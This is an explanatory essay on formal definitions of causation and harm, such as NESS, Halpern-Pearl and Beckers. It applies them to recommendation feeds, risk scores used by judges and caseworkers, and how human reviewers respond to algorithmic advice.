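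Halpern illustrates this difficulty with a case Wright discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. "Claire poisoned the tea" and "Pamela drank it" seem sufficient for her death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright answered that the poison could be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set of conditions any more sufficient, because once Pamela drinks the poisoned tea, she ends up dead whether or not she is still alive when the poison would take effect. He also asks where the list of conditions should stop, and whether it should include that she had no natural immunity or that nobody gave her an antidote.

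*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) uses the equations of a causal model to define "sufficient", which had been left too vague for a test that relies on it so heavily. Under this definition, a cause must lead to its effect through a chain of events that actually occurred, each a NESS cause of the next. The rival cause, the waiting clip, could have led to the injury only through her watching it at nine, which she didn't do, so there is no such chain. The chain from the eight o'clock feed to the injury needs only one link.

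Beckers also found a fault in the plain NESS test. If the first feed had not shown her the clip at eight and she had seen it on the rival at nine, plain NESS would count *not* showing her a dangerous clip as a cause of her injury, because it helped to bring about the nine o'clock viewing. Beckers's repair requires that a cause also make a difference to how the harm came about. A condition is not a cause if its alternative would have produced the same harm by the same route, or by part of that route. Showing her the clip at eight would have injured her more directly, without the later viewing on the rival, so not showing it no longer counts as a cause. In the original story, showing her the clip at eight still counts as a cause, because without it the harm would have come about by a different route.

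### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, kept the but-for test and changed the conditions under which one applies it. Their definition has gone through several versions. The one in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, has three conditions:

- **AC1.** The suspected cause and the harm both actually happened.
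- **AC2.** There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change the suspected cause, the harm does not happen.
- **AC3.** The suspected cause contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2 alone.

In symbols, AC2 requires some alternative value x′ and some set of variables W, with actual values w, for which

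[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬H

is true: set X to x′, hold W at w, and the harm is absent. If W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. The important restriction is that w must be what really happened. Under the two earlier versions an analyst could, within limits, suppose that other variables had taken values they never had, for instance that the second feed had not shown the clip.

To test the eight o'clock feed, we hold N at its actual value of 0, because she did not watch the clip on the rival, and set E to 0. Then H = max(0, 0) = 0, so AC2 holds and the feed was a cause. To test the rival, we set Q to 0. She has still seen the clip at eight, so H stays at 1 whichever variables we hold at their actual values, and the rival was not a cause. It was not part of a cause either, because changing E without changing Q is enough to make H 0, and AC3 excludes anything that isn't needed.

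The overdetermined case gives a different result. If we change only F₁ to 0, the only other variable we could hold at its actual value is F₂. That value is 1, so she gets hurt whether or not we hold it. F₁ alone therefore fails AC2, and so does F₂ alone. If we change both to 0 and hold nothing, H becomes 0, which means the pair meets AC2. It also meets AC3, because neither variable meets AC2 alone. So the cause of the injury is that both feeds showed her the clip, and each feed is only part of that cause.

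| What we are testing | But-for test | NESS, in Beckers's version | Modified Halpern-Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two feeds that both showed the clip | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| The feed that showed it at eight | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| The rival that would have shown it at nine | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often turn out to be parts of causes under this definition, so calling a feed "part of a cause" need not partly clear the company behind it. The label describes how the two feeds combined. If the user had needed to see the clip twice before trying the diet, the equation would be H = min(F₁, F₂), and each feed would be a cause by itself rather than part of one, because removing either would have prevented the injury. NESS calls each feed a cause in both situations. The modified definition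 distinguishes them, which is useful afterwards because either company could have prevented the injury by itself only if she needed two viewings.

### From causing an outcome to harming someone

Beckers and colleagues build their definition of harm on the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The default level of well-being, which they used to explain when a missing tip harms a waiter, is one half of it. The other half is a contrast. They don't ask only whether an action caused an outcome. They ask whether taking this action *rather than* a particular alternative caused this outcome *rather than* a particular better one. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

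- **H1.** She ends up below the default level of well-being.
- **H2.** For some alternative action and some better outcome, the action rather than the alternative caused what happened rather than the better outcome.

They speak of *strict* harm if a further condition holds:

- **H3.** She is no better off than she would really have been under that alternative.

In H2 we may hold some facts fixed when we consider the alternative, as the Halpern-Pearl definition allows, but in H3 we hold nothing fixed and let events follow from the alternative.

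If good health is the default, the user who saw the clip at eight is below it, so H1 holds. If we hold fixed that the nine o'clock viewing didn't happen, showing her the clip rather than not showing it caused injury rather than health, so H2 holds. If the feed had not shown her the clip, she would in fact have got the same injury from the rival, so seeing it earlier left her no better off, and H3 holds. The feed therefore strictly harmed her. If the rival's clip had promoted a diet that would have killed her, H3 would fail. The feed would still have harmed her, but its owner could argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse.

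The same paper gives an example with higher stakes. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two camps that are close together, and it is unclear which is which. One shelters civilian refugees, and the other belongs to rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone's software considers only the expected welfare of the refugees. By that measure, bombing looks safe, because it would save the refugees if it hit the rebels and leave them no worse off if it hit their own camp, since they were about to be killed anyway. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'.

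The refugees would all have died anyway, so the bombing fails the but-for test. Beckers and colleagues nonetheless start from the intuition that the drone harmed them, and their definition gives the same result. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody and remove the bombing, the refugees live. With staying alive as the default, H1 and H2 both hold. Any other answer from a definition of harm would be hard to accept here. A designer who scored the drone only by the number of deaths it added would count no harm from this bombing.

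The definition works less well for the two feeds that both showed the clip. H2 requires a cause, and each feed is only part of one, so by this definition neither feed alone harmed the user, although the two together did. An investigator who asks about one company at a time would miss the harm, so where causes may overlap, investigators have to consider them together.

The choice of causal test also changes how much harm is counted. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) revisits the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared. The first either cures a patient or does nothing, and the second either cures or kills. Using a but-for test against no treatment, Richens and colleagues put the harm at zero for the first treatment and at 10% of patients for the second. Beckers and colleagues put it at 16% and 20%.

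The second treatment's harm rate doubles because it counts every patient the treatment kills, including the half who would otherwise have died of the disease. The first treatment's rate rises instead because Beckers and colleagues compare it with every available option, not just with leaving the patient untreated. A fifth of its patients die, and if the two treatments' effects are independent, the other treatment would have cured 80% of those, or 16% of the total. Someone who compares two published harm rates needs to know which causal test and which alternatives produced each one.

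### Who chooses the variables?

The verdict on the eight o'clock feed depended on including N, the variable for a viewing that never happened. Without N, the natural equation is H = max(E, Q), meaning she gets hurt if the feed shows her the clip or the rival has it waiting. This has the same form as the two-feed case. The feed is now only part of a cause, and so is the rival, which showed her nothing, even though the events of the evening are the same. Halpern makes the same observation about the standard example in this literature, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. A model that records only who threw doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

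Adding variables can also change a verdict in the other direction. In the example of the two feeds that both showed the clip, suppose we add three variables for how the user came by it: from the first feed only, from the second only, or from both. The user actually got it from both, so the other two variables are 0. If we hold those two at 0 and set F₁ to 0, there is no longer any route to the injury. The first feed is therefore now a cause outright and, by symmetry, so is the second.

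Adding a variable for only the second feed creates a worse problem. Suppose the model includes a variable B, which is 1 if the second feed shows the clip and the first does not, and 0 otherwise. The equation H = max(F₁, B) predicts the same injuries as before for every combination of the two feeds. But when B is held at its actual value of 0, the first feed counts as a cause and the second is no longer even part of one. An expert working for the second company could clear the company by choosing this model.

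Halpern constructs both of these models for a forest fire with two sources, each sufficient to cause it, and defends them. He argues that including variables for the mechanism in a model suggests we care about the mechanism, so the answer should reflect it. He also sees it as an advantage that causation is relative to a model, because the dispute is then about which model better describes the world, as he thinks it should be. That is a fair reply to the charge that the definition is arbitrary, but it is less help to a judge whose two experts present different models that both fit the facts.

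Adding variables gives a modeller only limited control over the verdict. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) suggests that extra variables along an existing path don't change the verdict, but variables that open a new path can. Inserting "she watched to the end" between the clip and the diet shouldn't change the verdict. Inserting N changed it because N connected the eight o'clock feed to what would have happened on the rival.

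In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) showed formally, using an earlier version of the definition, that adding variables to a model can flip a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even if each new variable preserves all the relations in the old model. Halpern's remedy is to count an alternative situation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Under suitable assumptions about normality, new variables can change a verdict from "cause" to "not a cause" but never back.

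However, a rule that admits only equally normal alternatives could clear the whole industry. If every feed shows diet clips to worried teenagers, a feed that doesn't is abnormal, and the rule would exclude it as a comparison. The same problem arose when a company used "ranked in the normal way" as its comparison case. If an analyst uses normality at all, it has to include what companies ought to do as well as what they usually do.

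Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values a variable can take. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause an injury. The first factory is a cause on any test, since without it only 13 units would have reached the water. Under the earlier definition, the second is a cause only if the first could have discharged some intermediate amount, such as 4 units, because the injury would then have depended on the second factory's 13. Halpern suggests settling this by what the first factory could actually do. If it had only an on-off switch, it could not have discharged 4 units, so the second factory would not be a cause. A feed is more like a factory that can adjust its discharge, since an app can show a user any number of dieting videos.

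Under the 2015 definition, however, the second factory is never a cause, whatever settings the dial allows. This is because we may hold the first factory only at its actual 15, which is already enough to cause the harm. Different versions of one definition can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same defendant, so a report should name the version it uses.

Two precautions remove most of an investigator's freedom to change the verdict by choosing different variables. First, an added variable should stand for something that records could confirm or refute. N does, because the rival's logs would show whether she opened the app at nine, whereas B only names a combination of two other variables. Second, the model should treat the parties alike, so anyone who adds "the second feed without the first" must also add "the first feed without the second". With both added, the two feeds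 again get the same verdict. If two reasonable models still lead to different conclusions, the investigator should report both and say which fact would decide between them.

### Harm from many tiny contributions

Suppose a feed shows a clip to a wider audience, including the injured user, once 1,000 people have watched it to the end, and 1,500 do. No single viewing passes the but-for test, because the other 1,499 would have been enough. But every viewing passes the NESS test, because it belongs to a set of 1,000 viewings that is enough to spread the clip and would fall short without it. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, every group of 501 viewings is a cause, because stopping the spread requires removing at least 501, and each viewing is part of such a group.

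So each viewer contributed, on either definition. Philosophers have argued since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) over whether that gives anyone a reason to behave differently. In one of Parfit's cases, which McMahan (2021) sets out, each of a thousand people can press a button that gives a thousand victims a shock too weak to feel. Together the shocks amount to torture, yet each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it was a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation* (Petersson, 2004) explains that Parfit's argument rested mainly on intuitions about sets of acts that overdetermine a harm.

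*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011), which grew out of Parfit's chapter, is a leading defence of the view that individual acts matter by their own effects. On this view, large changes have thresholds, and any one act might cross one. Suppose a feed adds 1,000 users to a clip's audience after every 1,000 complete viewings. A viewer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the next addition, so on average her viewing sends the clip to one more person.

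Julia Nefsky is the best-known critic of this argument, and she uses another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will carry it to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each additional pint gives each man about a drop more. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) borrows Kagan's distinction between the "underlying dimension", here the water in the cart, and the outcome people care about, here the men's thirst. Each pint certainly changes the amount of water, but it is much less clear that it ever changes how thirsty anyone feels.

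Kagan's side answers that if no drop ever made a difference, ten thousand drops could not make one. Nefsky regards this as an old paradox about vague words that everyone has to face, not as a refutation. She proposes that an act can help bring about a result, and so not be pointless, even if the result would have been the same without it.

For feeds, each side seems right about a different part of the chain. Ranking software compares numbers, so there is an exact point at which one more viewing lifts a clip above its competitor. Kagan's reasoning applies even if that point shifts by the minute and nobody can find it. The videos' effect on the person watching them seems closer to the water case. If she sees 300 dieting videos in a month and comes to hate her body, there may be no single video that made her feel worse than she did before it. An investigator who tested the videos one by one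 would find each of them harmless despite her injury, and so should test the month's feed as a whole.

Thresholds don't help when somebody else would have done the same thing instead. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, separates this problem from the problem of tiny effects. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. George's work might have an enormous effect, but the research goes ahead either way, so his taking the job makes no expected difference. Someone who makes a diet clip is in the same position if a dozen others would post a near copy that day.

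Venkatesh adds that replacement is usually only partial. For example, cutting one's own carbon emissions by a tonne probably cuts the world's total by less than a tonne. Similarly, closing the app would prevent only 20 of the 500 injuries, because its users would move to a rival.

### Reporting two findings

An investigator should report separately whether the output was a cause and whether it made things worse. The first finding should state the causal model, the definition of causation, and which facts were held fixed. The second should state the comparison case, in which everything else can change in response. For the user who saw the clip at eight, a report might read: "The feed's recommendation was a cause of her injury. She was no worse off than she would have been that evening without it, because she would have seen the clip on another app an hour later."

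Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test is also a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. So if an injury would not have happened without the recommendation, the recommendation was a cause of it. But even if the injury would have happened anyway, the recommendation may still have been a cause. For example, if removing a feed in an experiment leaves the number of injuries unchanged, that is evidence that the feed did not raise the total, but the feed may still have caused many of the injuries.

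The two findings can differ widely across a population. Suppose that 450 of the 500 users per 100,000 whom the diet injured in a year took it up from a clip that engagement ranking had shown them. Suppose also that 400 users would have been injured if posts had been in date order, and that all 400 were also injured under the ranking. The ranking was then a cause of 450 injuries but added 100, because the other 350 people would have found the diet another way and been injured anyway. A campaigner who says that date order would have prevented 450 injuries is wrong by 350, and so is a company that says its ranking injured only 100 people.

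## Accounting for the person who acts on the output

In the simplest model of the diet case, a user follows the diet if and only if the feed recommends it. Few officials respond to software so mechanically. A caseworker may have made up her mind before she sees a risk score, or she may follow the score against her own judgement. People often avoid finding out which happened. Some say the software caused nothing because the caseworker made the decision, while others ignore her role and blame the software for every harm that followed a bad score.

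### Does a free choice cut off earlier causes?

The best-known argument that a person's decision breaks the causal link between the software and the harm comes from Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. They imagine a man who throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the fire. If the flames are about to die out and a second man deliberately pours fuel on them, only the second man caused the forest fire. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state the general rule that a voluntary act between someone's conduct and a harm usually stops us from tracing the harm back to that conduct.

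To count as voluntary, an act has to be free, deliberate and informed, and in the clearest cases the person intends the harm. A police officer who believes a mistaken low rating from VioGén is badly informed about the danger and doesn't want anyone to die. So even on Hart and Honoré's terms, her decision doesn't stop the rating from being a cause. But a husband who then kills his wife acts freely and means to do it. The rule seems to make him the only cause of the death, which would exclude both the police decision and the score.

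One reply is that some free acts are foreseeable. The MIT notes mention someone who leaves a car unlocked in an area with many thefts. The thief acts freely, but the lock was there to prevent theft. Hart and Honoré allowed for such cases by treating carelessly providing an opportunity as a separate ground of responsibility. Spain built VioGén because some men choose to attack their partners, so one man's choice to do so doesn't rule out that a wrong rating played a part.

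Another reply is that people can induce free acts by supplying reasons for them. In his essay "Causing Voluntary Actions", Joel Feinberg argued against Hart and Honoré that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and that the more predictable the act is, the less it breaks the causal connection to what came before. A recommendation to an official is an inducement of this kind. An agency buys a risk score hoping it will sometimes change its staff's decisions.

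A defender of Hart and Honoré can answer that a judge, unlike a breeze, decides freely, and that no law of nature connects a recommendation to her ruling. The question is then whether free decisions can depend on an output in a regular way. The evidence suggests that they can. In a Wisconsin trial of a risk score, judges were free to ignore it. Yet when the software recommended bail, judges required it for 43% of arrestees if they couldn't see the recommendation and 52% if they could.

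An intermediary's freedom to choose matters for blame, and courts have their own rules on superseding causes. But that freedom doesn't determine whether the output made a difference to what she did.

### Measuring the effect on the decision

That difference has a simple definition:

effect on the decision = rate of acting with the output − rate of acting without it

The rate at which people act with the output and the rate at which they would have acted without it must refer to the same kind of case. In an invented example, a child-protection agency uses a score that wrongly flags 1,000 families as dangerous to their children. Caseworkers act against 300 of those families, for instance by opening an investigation. Without the flag, they would have acted against 180 of the same families. The flag raises the rate of action by 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, which amounts to 120 more wrongful actions.

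Someone who thinks the caseworkers' decisions break the causal chain would attribute none of the 300 actions to the flag, while someone who ignores the caseworkers would attribute all 300 to it. The flag has raised the number of wrongful actions by two-thirds, even though staff reject 70% of wrong flags, a true figure that the agency could cite to suggest careful review.

People can also agree with a system often when it changes few of their decisions. Suppose caseworkers in another office act against 700 of 1,000 wrongly flagged families and would have acted against 690 of those 700 without the flag. They agree with the flag much more often than their colleagues do, but it adds only 10 wrongful actions. For the same reason, VioGén's 95% acceptance rate does not show how much it influences the police.

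Like any count of excess cases, the 120 is a net figure. A flag may also prevent an investigation, by leading a caseworker who already suspects a family to look more closely and clear them.

To measure the harm, we need to know what the extra decisions led to. If 30 of the 120 extra actions led to the wrongful removal of a child who would otherwise have stayed at home, the flag added 30 wrongful removals. Estimating that number from the removal rate among the other 180 families would be risky, because caseworkers would have acted against those families anyway, so their files probably looked worse.

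### Direct and indirect harm

A flag can also hurt a family without changing any caseworker's decision. Suppose the agency's computer automatically delays benefit payments by one week for every flagged family, and a caseworker who acts on the flag delays them by another ten weeks. The flag causes direct harm through the automatic delay and indirect harm through the caseworker. Philosophers and statisticians use the term "path-specific" for harm measured along one of these routes.

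Let F be 1 if the software flags the family and D be 1 if a caseworker acts. The delay in weeks is F + 10D. To find the direct harm, we remove the flag while holding the caseworker's decision fixed. To find the indirect harm, we let the decision change as it would without the flag and leave the automatic delay alone. For the 1,000 families:

| Route | Calculation | Weeks of delay added |
|---|---|---|
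| Direct, through the automatic delay | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
| Indirect, through caseworkers' decisions | 120 × 10 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 2,200 |

If the agency replies that its caseworkers made the decisions, that applies only to the 1,200 weeks. Stopping the automatic delay would remove the other 1,000 weeks without changing how anyone reviews a case.

The two parts don't always add up to the total. Suppose a caseworker's action delays payments by 12 weeks if the family is flagged and by 10 if it isn't. The total rises to 2,800 weeks. The flag adds 1,360 weeks with the original 180 decisions held fixed, and the 120 extra decisions add 1,200 at 10 weeks each. The remaining 240 weeks arise only because the flag both increased the number of actions and made each one's delay longer, so an analyst should report those 240 weeks separately.

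Measuring only direct harm can miss the effect of advice altogether. If a tool harms people only by influencing officials, holding the officials' decisions fixed gives a direct harm of zero, however bad the advice is. Holding the other thief's conduct fixed made sense in the robbery case from Richens and colleagues, but here the harm happens through the officials' decisions, so the calculation has to let those decisions change with the advice.

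### Did the intermediary have a real choice?

The effect on the decision shows how much the output mattered, but an effect of the same size can come from careful officials or from people who had no practical way to refuse. An investigator can distinguish these situations by asking:

- Did the person have time to consider the output and do something else?
- Did she have information that the software lacked?
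- Did the rules allow her to refuse?
- What would refusing have cost her?
- Which mistakes would her employer or the public have punished?
- How often do people in her position refuse, and are they right when they do?

A person can nominally have a choice but too little time to make it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a US government investigation of crashes involving driver-assistance software. In many of the crashes, the software returned control to the driver less than one second before impact.

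The information available to a person acting on an AI system's output includes how earlier cases turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that people and AI may have performed poorly together in earlier research partly because of how researchers study such teams. People who see the correct answer after each case can learn how good the advice and their own judgement are. Many officials never get that feedback. For example, a caseworker who removes a child can't observe what would have happened if the child had stayed at home.

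A person may have full authority to reject a system's output and still find it too risky to do so. Hoffmann's example is NarxCare, a program that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker emphasises that the score should inform decisions, not automate them. But many states require prescribers to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can search its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and patients with a legitimate need have struggled to get medication. No rule forbids these doctors to override a score, so an investigator who looked only at formal authority would miss the pressure on them.

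A judge's incentives can push toward harshness or leniency. For *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) interviewed judges in Virginia. Many said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A low score can protect a judge from criticism if the person reoffends. Virginia introduced a risk score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended sentence range, yet their sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover to be lenient, but they did not test this explanation.

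Loyalty to an employer can also impair oversight. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a European Commission study in which human overseers gave correct oversight only about half the time, mainly because they wanted to comply with their organisation's goals. Concern for reputation can instead make people rely on AI too little. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers in a "public" condition followed AI recommendations less often than the control group. The researcher matched this lower rate by overruling 14% of the recommendations that the control group had accepted.

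### Judges with and without a risk score

It is hard to know how often people would have acted without the output, because an official who has seen a score can't reliably say what she would have done otherwise. The best solution is to withhold the score at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, and believe theirs was the first such field trial of a risk score in criminal justice (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

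The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, including a violent one. Another formula turns these estimates into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Judges could ignore the recommendation. They also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job and family.

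In the first 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on decisions. But an average over all cases can conceal an effect, because a score that makes judges harsher to some people and more lenient to others may leave the total unchanged. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later analysed the same trial and published counts that allow a separate calculation for each recommendation:

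| Software's recommendation | Judges required bail without seeing it | Judges required bail after seeing it | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 |
| Release without bail | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 |

(The differences come from the unrounded rates.)

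The score therefore moved decisions in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Agreement can also be a misleading measure of the recommendation's influence. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 76% of cases, but judges who hadn't seen it made the same decision as the software in 70%, so showing it to them added only about 6 percentage points.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, confirmed that the score changed judges' decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, judges released 45% without bail when they had the score and 58% when they didn't. But the score had no measurable effect on new crime, missed court dates or days in jail before the case ended. For example, 28% of people committed a new crime when judges had the score,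 compared with 27% when they didn't.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail itself seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If the second explanation is right, even a much better score could have prevented little crime. An investigator who looked only at the effect on decisions would have assumed consequences that the trial did not find.

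### Counting mistakes that nobody can observe

In the caseworker example, we assumed that all 1,000 flags were wrong. In real cases, it is hard to know which flags are wrong. Once a judge requires bail, nobody can see how the person would have behaved if the judge had released them without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they see.

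Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a randomised trial can still show how many mistakes the score adds. Suppose each group has 1,000 arrestees, 700 of whom would stay out of trouble if released without bail. The researchers don't know this number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

1. In the group without the score, the records show that 550 people went free without bail and stayed out of trouble. Judges therefore required bail needlessly from 700 − 550 = 150 people.
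2. In the group with the score, the records show 520 such people, so judges required bail needlessly from 700 − 520 = 180.
3. The score added 180 − 150 = 30 needless bail decisions.

The unknown 700 cancels out. If it were 750, the two counts would be 200 and 230, and the difference would still be 30. The subtraction works only if the score affects arrestees solely through the judge's decision. If judges told arrestees their scores and this changed how the arrestees behaved, the score would also affect them directly, and the subtraction would no longer work.

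With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in judges' mistakes when they saw the score. They also estimated what would have happened if the software had decided alone, but they could calculate only a range because no group in the trial had that arrangement. The range was narrow enough to show that following the software every time would have led to more needless bail than leaving the decision to judges. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same information, but this is weak evidence of how current models would do.

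### Judges who followed a score selectively

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores were just above or just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation. These people are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

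Judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the risk score recommended for diversion, and they were consistently more lenient toward young defendants than the score recommended. Young people receive high scores because age is a strong predictor of crime, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in simulations where judges followed every recommendation. Someone who evaluated the software alone would therefore have greatly overestimated its effect on young defendants.

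Human discretion did not always reduce harm. In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities in sentencing grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Neither a test of the software nor a study of judges working without scores would have revealed this unequal response.

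The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration rates. The earlier paper also found that judges seemed to use the score less over time, so an effect measured in a tool's first year may be wrong for its fifth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that address this problem.

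### When people follow wrong advice

Hoffmann describes two biases that can make reviewers accept bad outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. Anchoring bias is the tendency to start from the machine's prediction and stay close to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these problems, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

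*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on over-reliance in which tutors and people recruited online answered questions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5% of the time, so expertise gave the tutors some protection. Participants who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions, which shows that the wrong labels misled people. But the AI did not cause all of the errors, because some people would have made the same mistakes without it.

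In courts, by contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on criminal justice risk scores, *Man and Machine* (2026), found that the scores had modest effects and that judges often declined to follow them. It found no sign that judges generally over-rely on the scores, but it warns that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States. Judges also have legal authority to disagree with a score and information beyond it, which many participants in experiments lack. We therefore can't assume that a hurried benefits clerk behaves like an American judge, or that a judge behaves like someone answering questions online.

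### Why an accurate model can do more harm

Developers often defend a tool by citing its accuracy. Accuracy matters, but the harm also depends on how people respond to the tool's mistakes. Suppose an agency is choosing between two scores for the same families:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Families wrongly flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Caseworkers act against | 60 | 50 |
| They would have acted without the flag against | 10 | 20 |
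| Wrongful actions the flag adds | 50 | 30 |

Score A produces half as many false accusations as score B but adds more wrongful actions, so the number of wrongful actions can't be worked out from the number of false accusations alone. This could happen because caseworkers have learned that A is usually right and no longer check it, while B's frequent mistakes keep them alert. A full comparison would also count the children each score helps to protect, and A might still be the better choice.

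Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point by separating three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and what happens when people use it as advice. A tool that does well on one may not do well on the next. For example, it may outperform judges but change nothing because they ignore it. The result can also vary between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Others were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict whether someone would misbehave before trial.

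### Detecting review in name only

An organisation may say that a person checks every output when that person approves nearly everything. Hoffmann's clearest example is ETS, which ran an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. To catch people who took the test for others, ETS used voice-recognition software, which flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They agreed on more than half of the flagged tests and classed the rest as questionable. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

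Any one of these decisions could have looked reasonable, and the problem is visible only in the totals. A cheating rate of 97% is hardly believable, and the reviewers cleared nobody. The share of flags they confirmed would have been a poor warning sign, because they stopped short of calling almost half of the tests invalid.

An acceptance rate is more informative alongside an error rate. If 10 of every 100 ratings are wrong and officers accept 95, they can correct at most five of the 10 errors. If their refusals are no better than random, they will correct about one of the 20 errors in every 200 ratings.

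Other checks need more than the totals. An agency can ask officials to record a provisional decision before they see the output, which shows how often they change their minds and in which direction. It can compare how long they spend on cases where the output is plausible with how long they spend on cases where it conflicts with the file. It can also add outputs it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the officials approve, provided that someone stops those decisions before they reach a real family. If officials approve the wrong outputs as readily as the others, their approval is no evidence that they checked the others.

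## Measuring what a feed does to its users

In the invented diet case, engagement ranking led to 500 injuries per 100,000 users in a year, and date order would have led to 400. A real investigator could count the 500 but would have to estimate the 400, because the feed wasn't in date order that year. She could base the estimate on users who were switched to another feed, accounts run by software, or places where the app arrived late. Each gives a slightly different comparison, so results that seem to conflict are often answers to different questions.

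Many of the studies measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political party than toward the other. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and a shift of 0.5 moves someone from the 50th to about the 69th.

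### Moving users to a date-ordered feed

People who choose a date-ordered feed may differ from those who don't, so the best test assigns feeds at random. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a project with Meta. Users on the date-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Over three months, their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

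The trial was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. It is therefore good evidence that switching to date order had no large, quick effect on the average participant, but it could have missed a smaller or slower effect.

Other trials in the same project removed or reduced one kind of content at a time. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a trial with 23,377 Facebook users that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports a trial with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users that removed political adverts for some of them in the six weeks before the election. The researchers detected no effect on knowledge or polarization.

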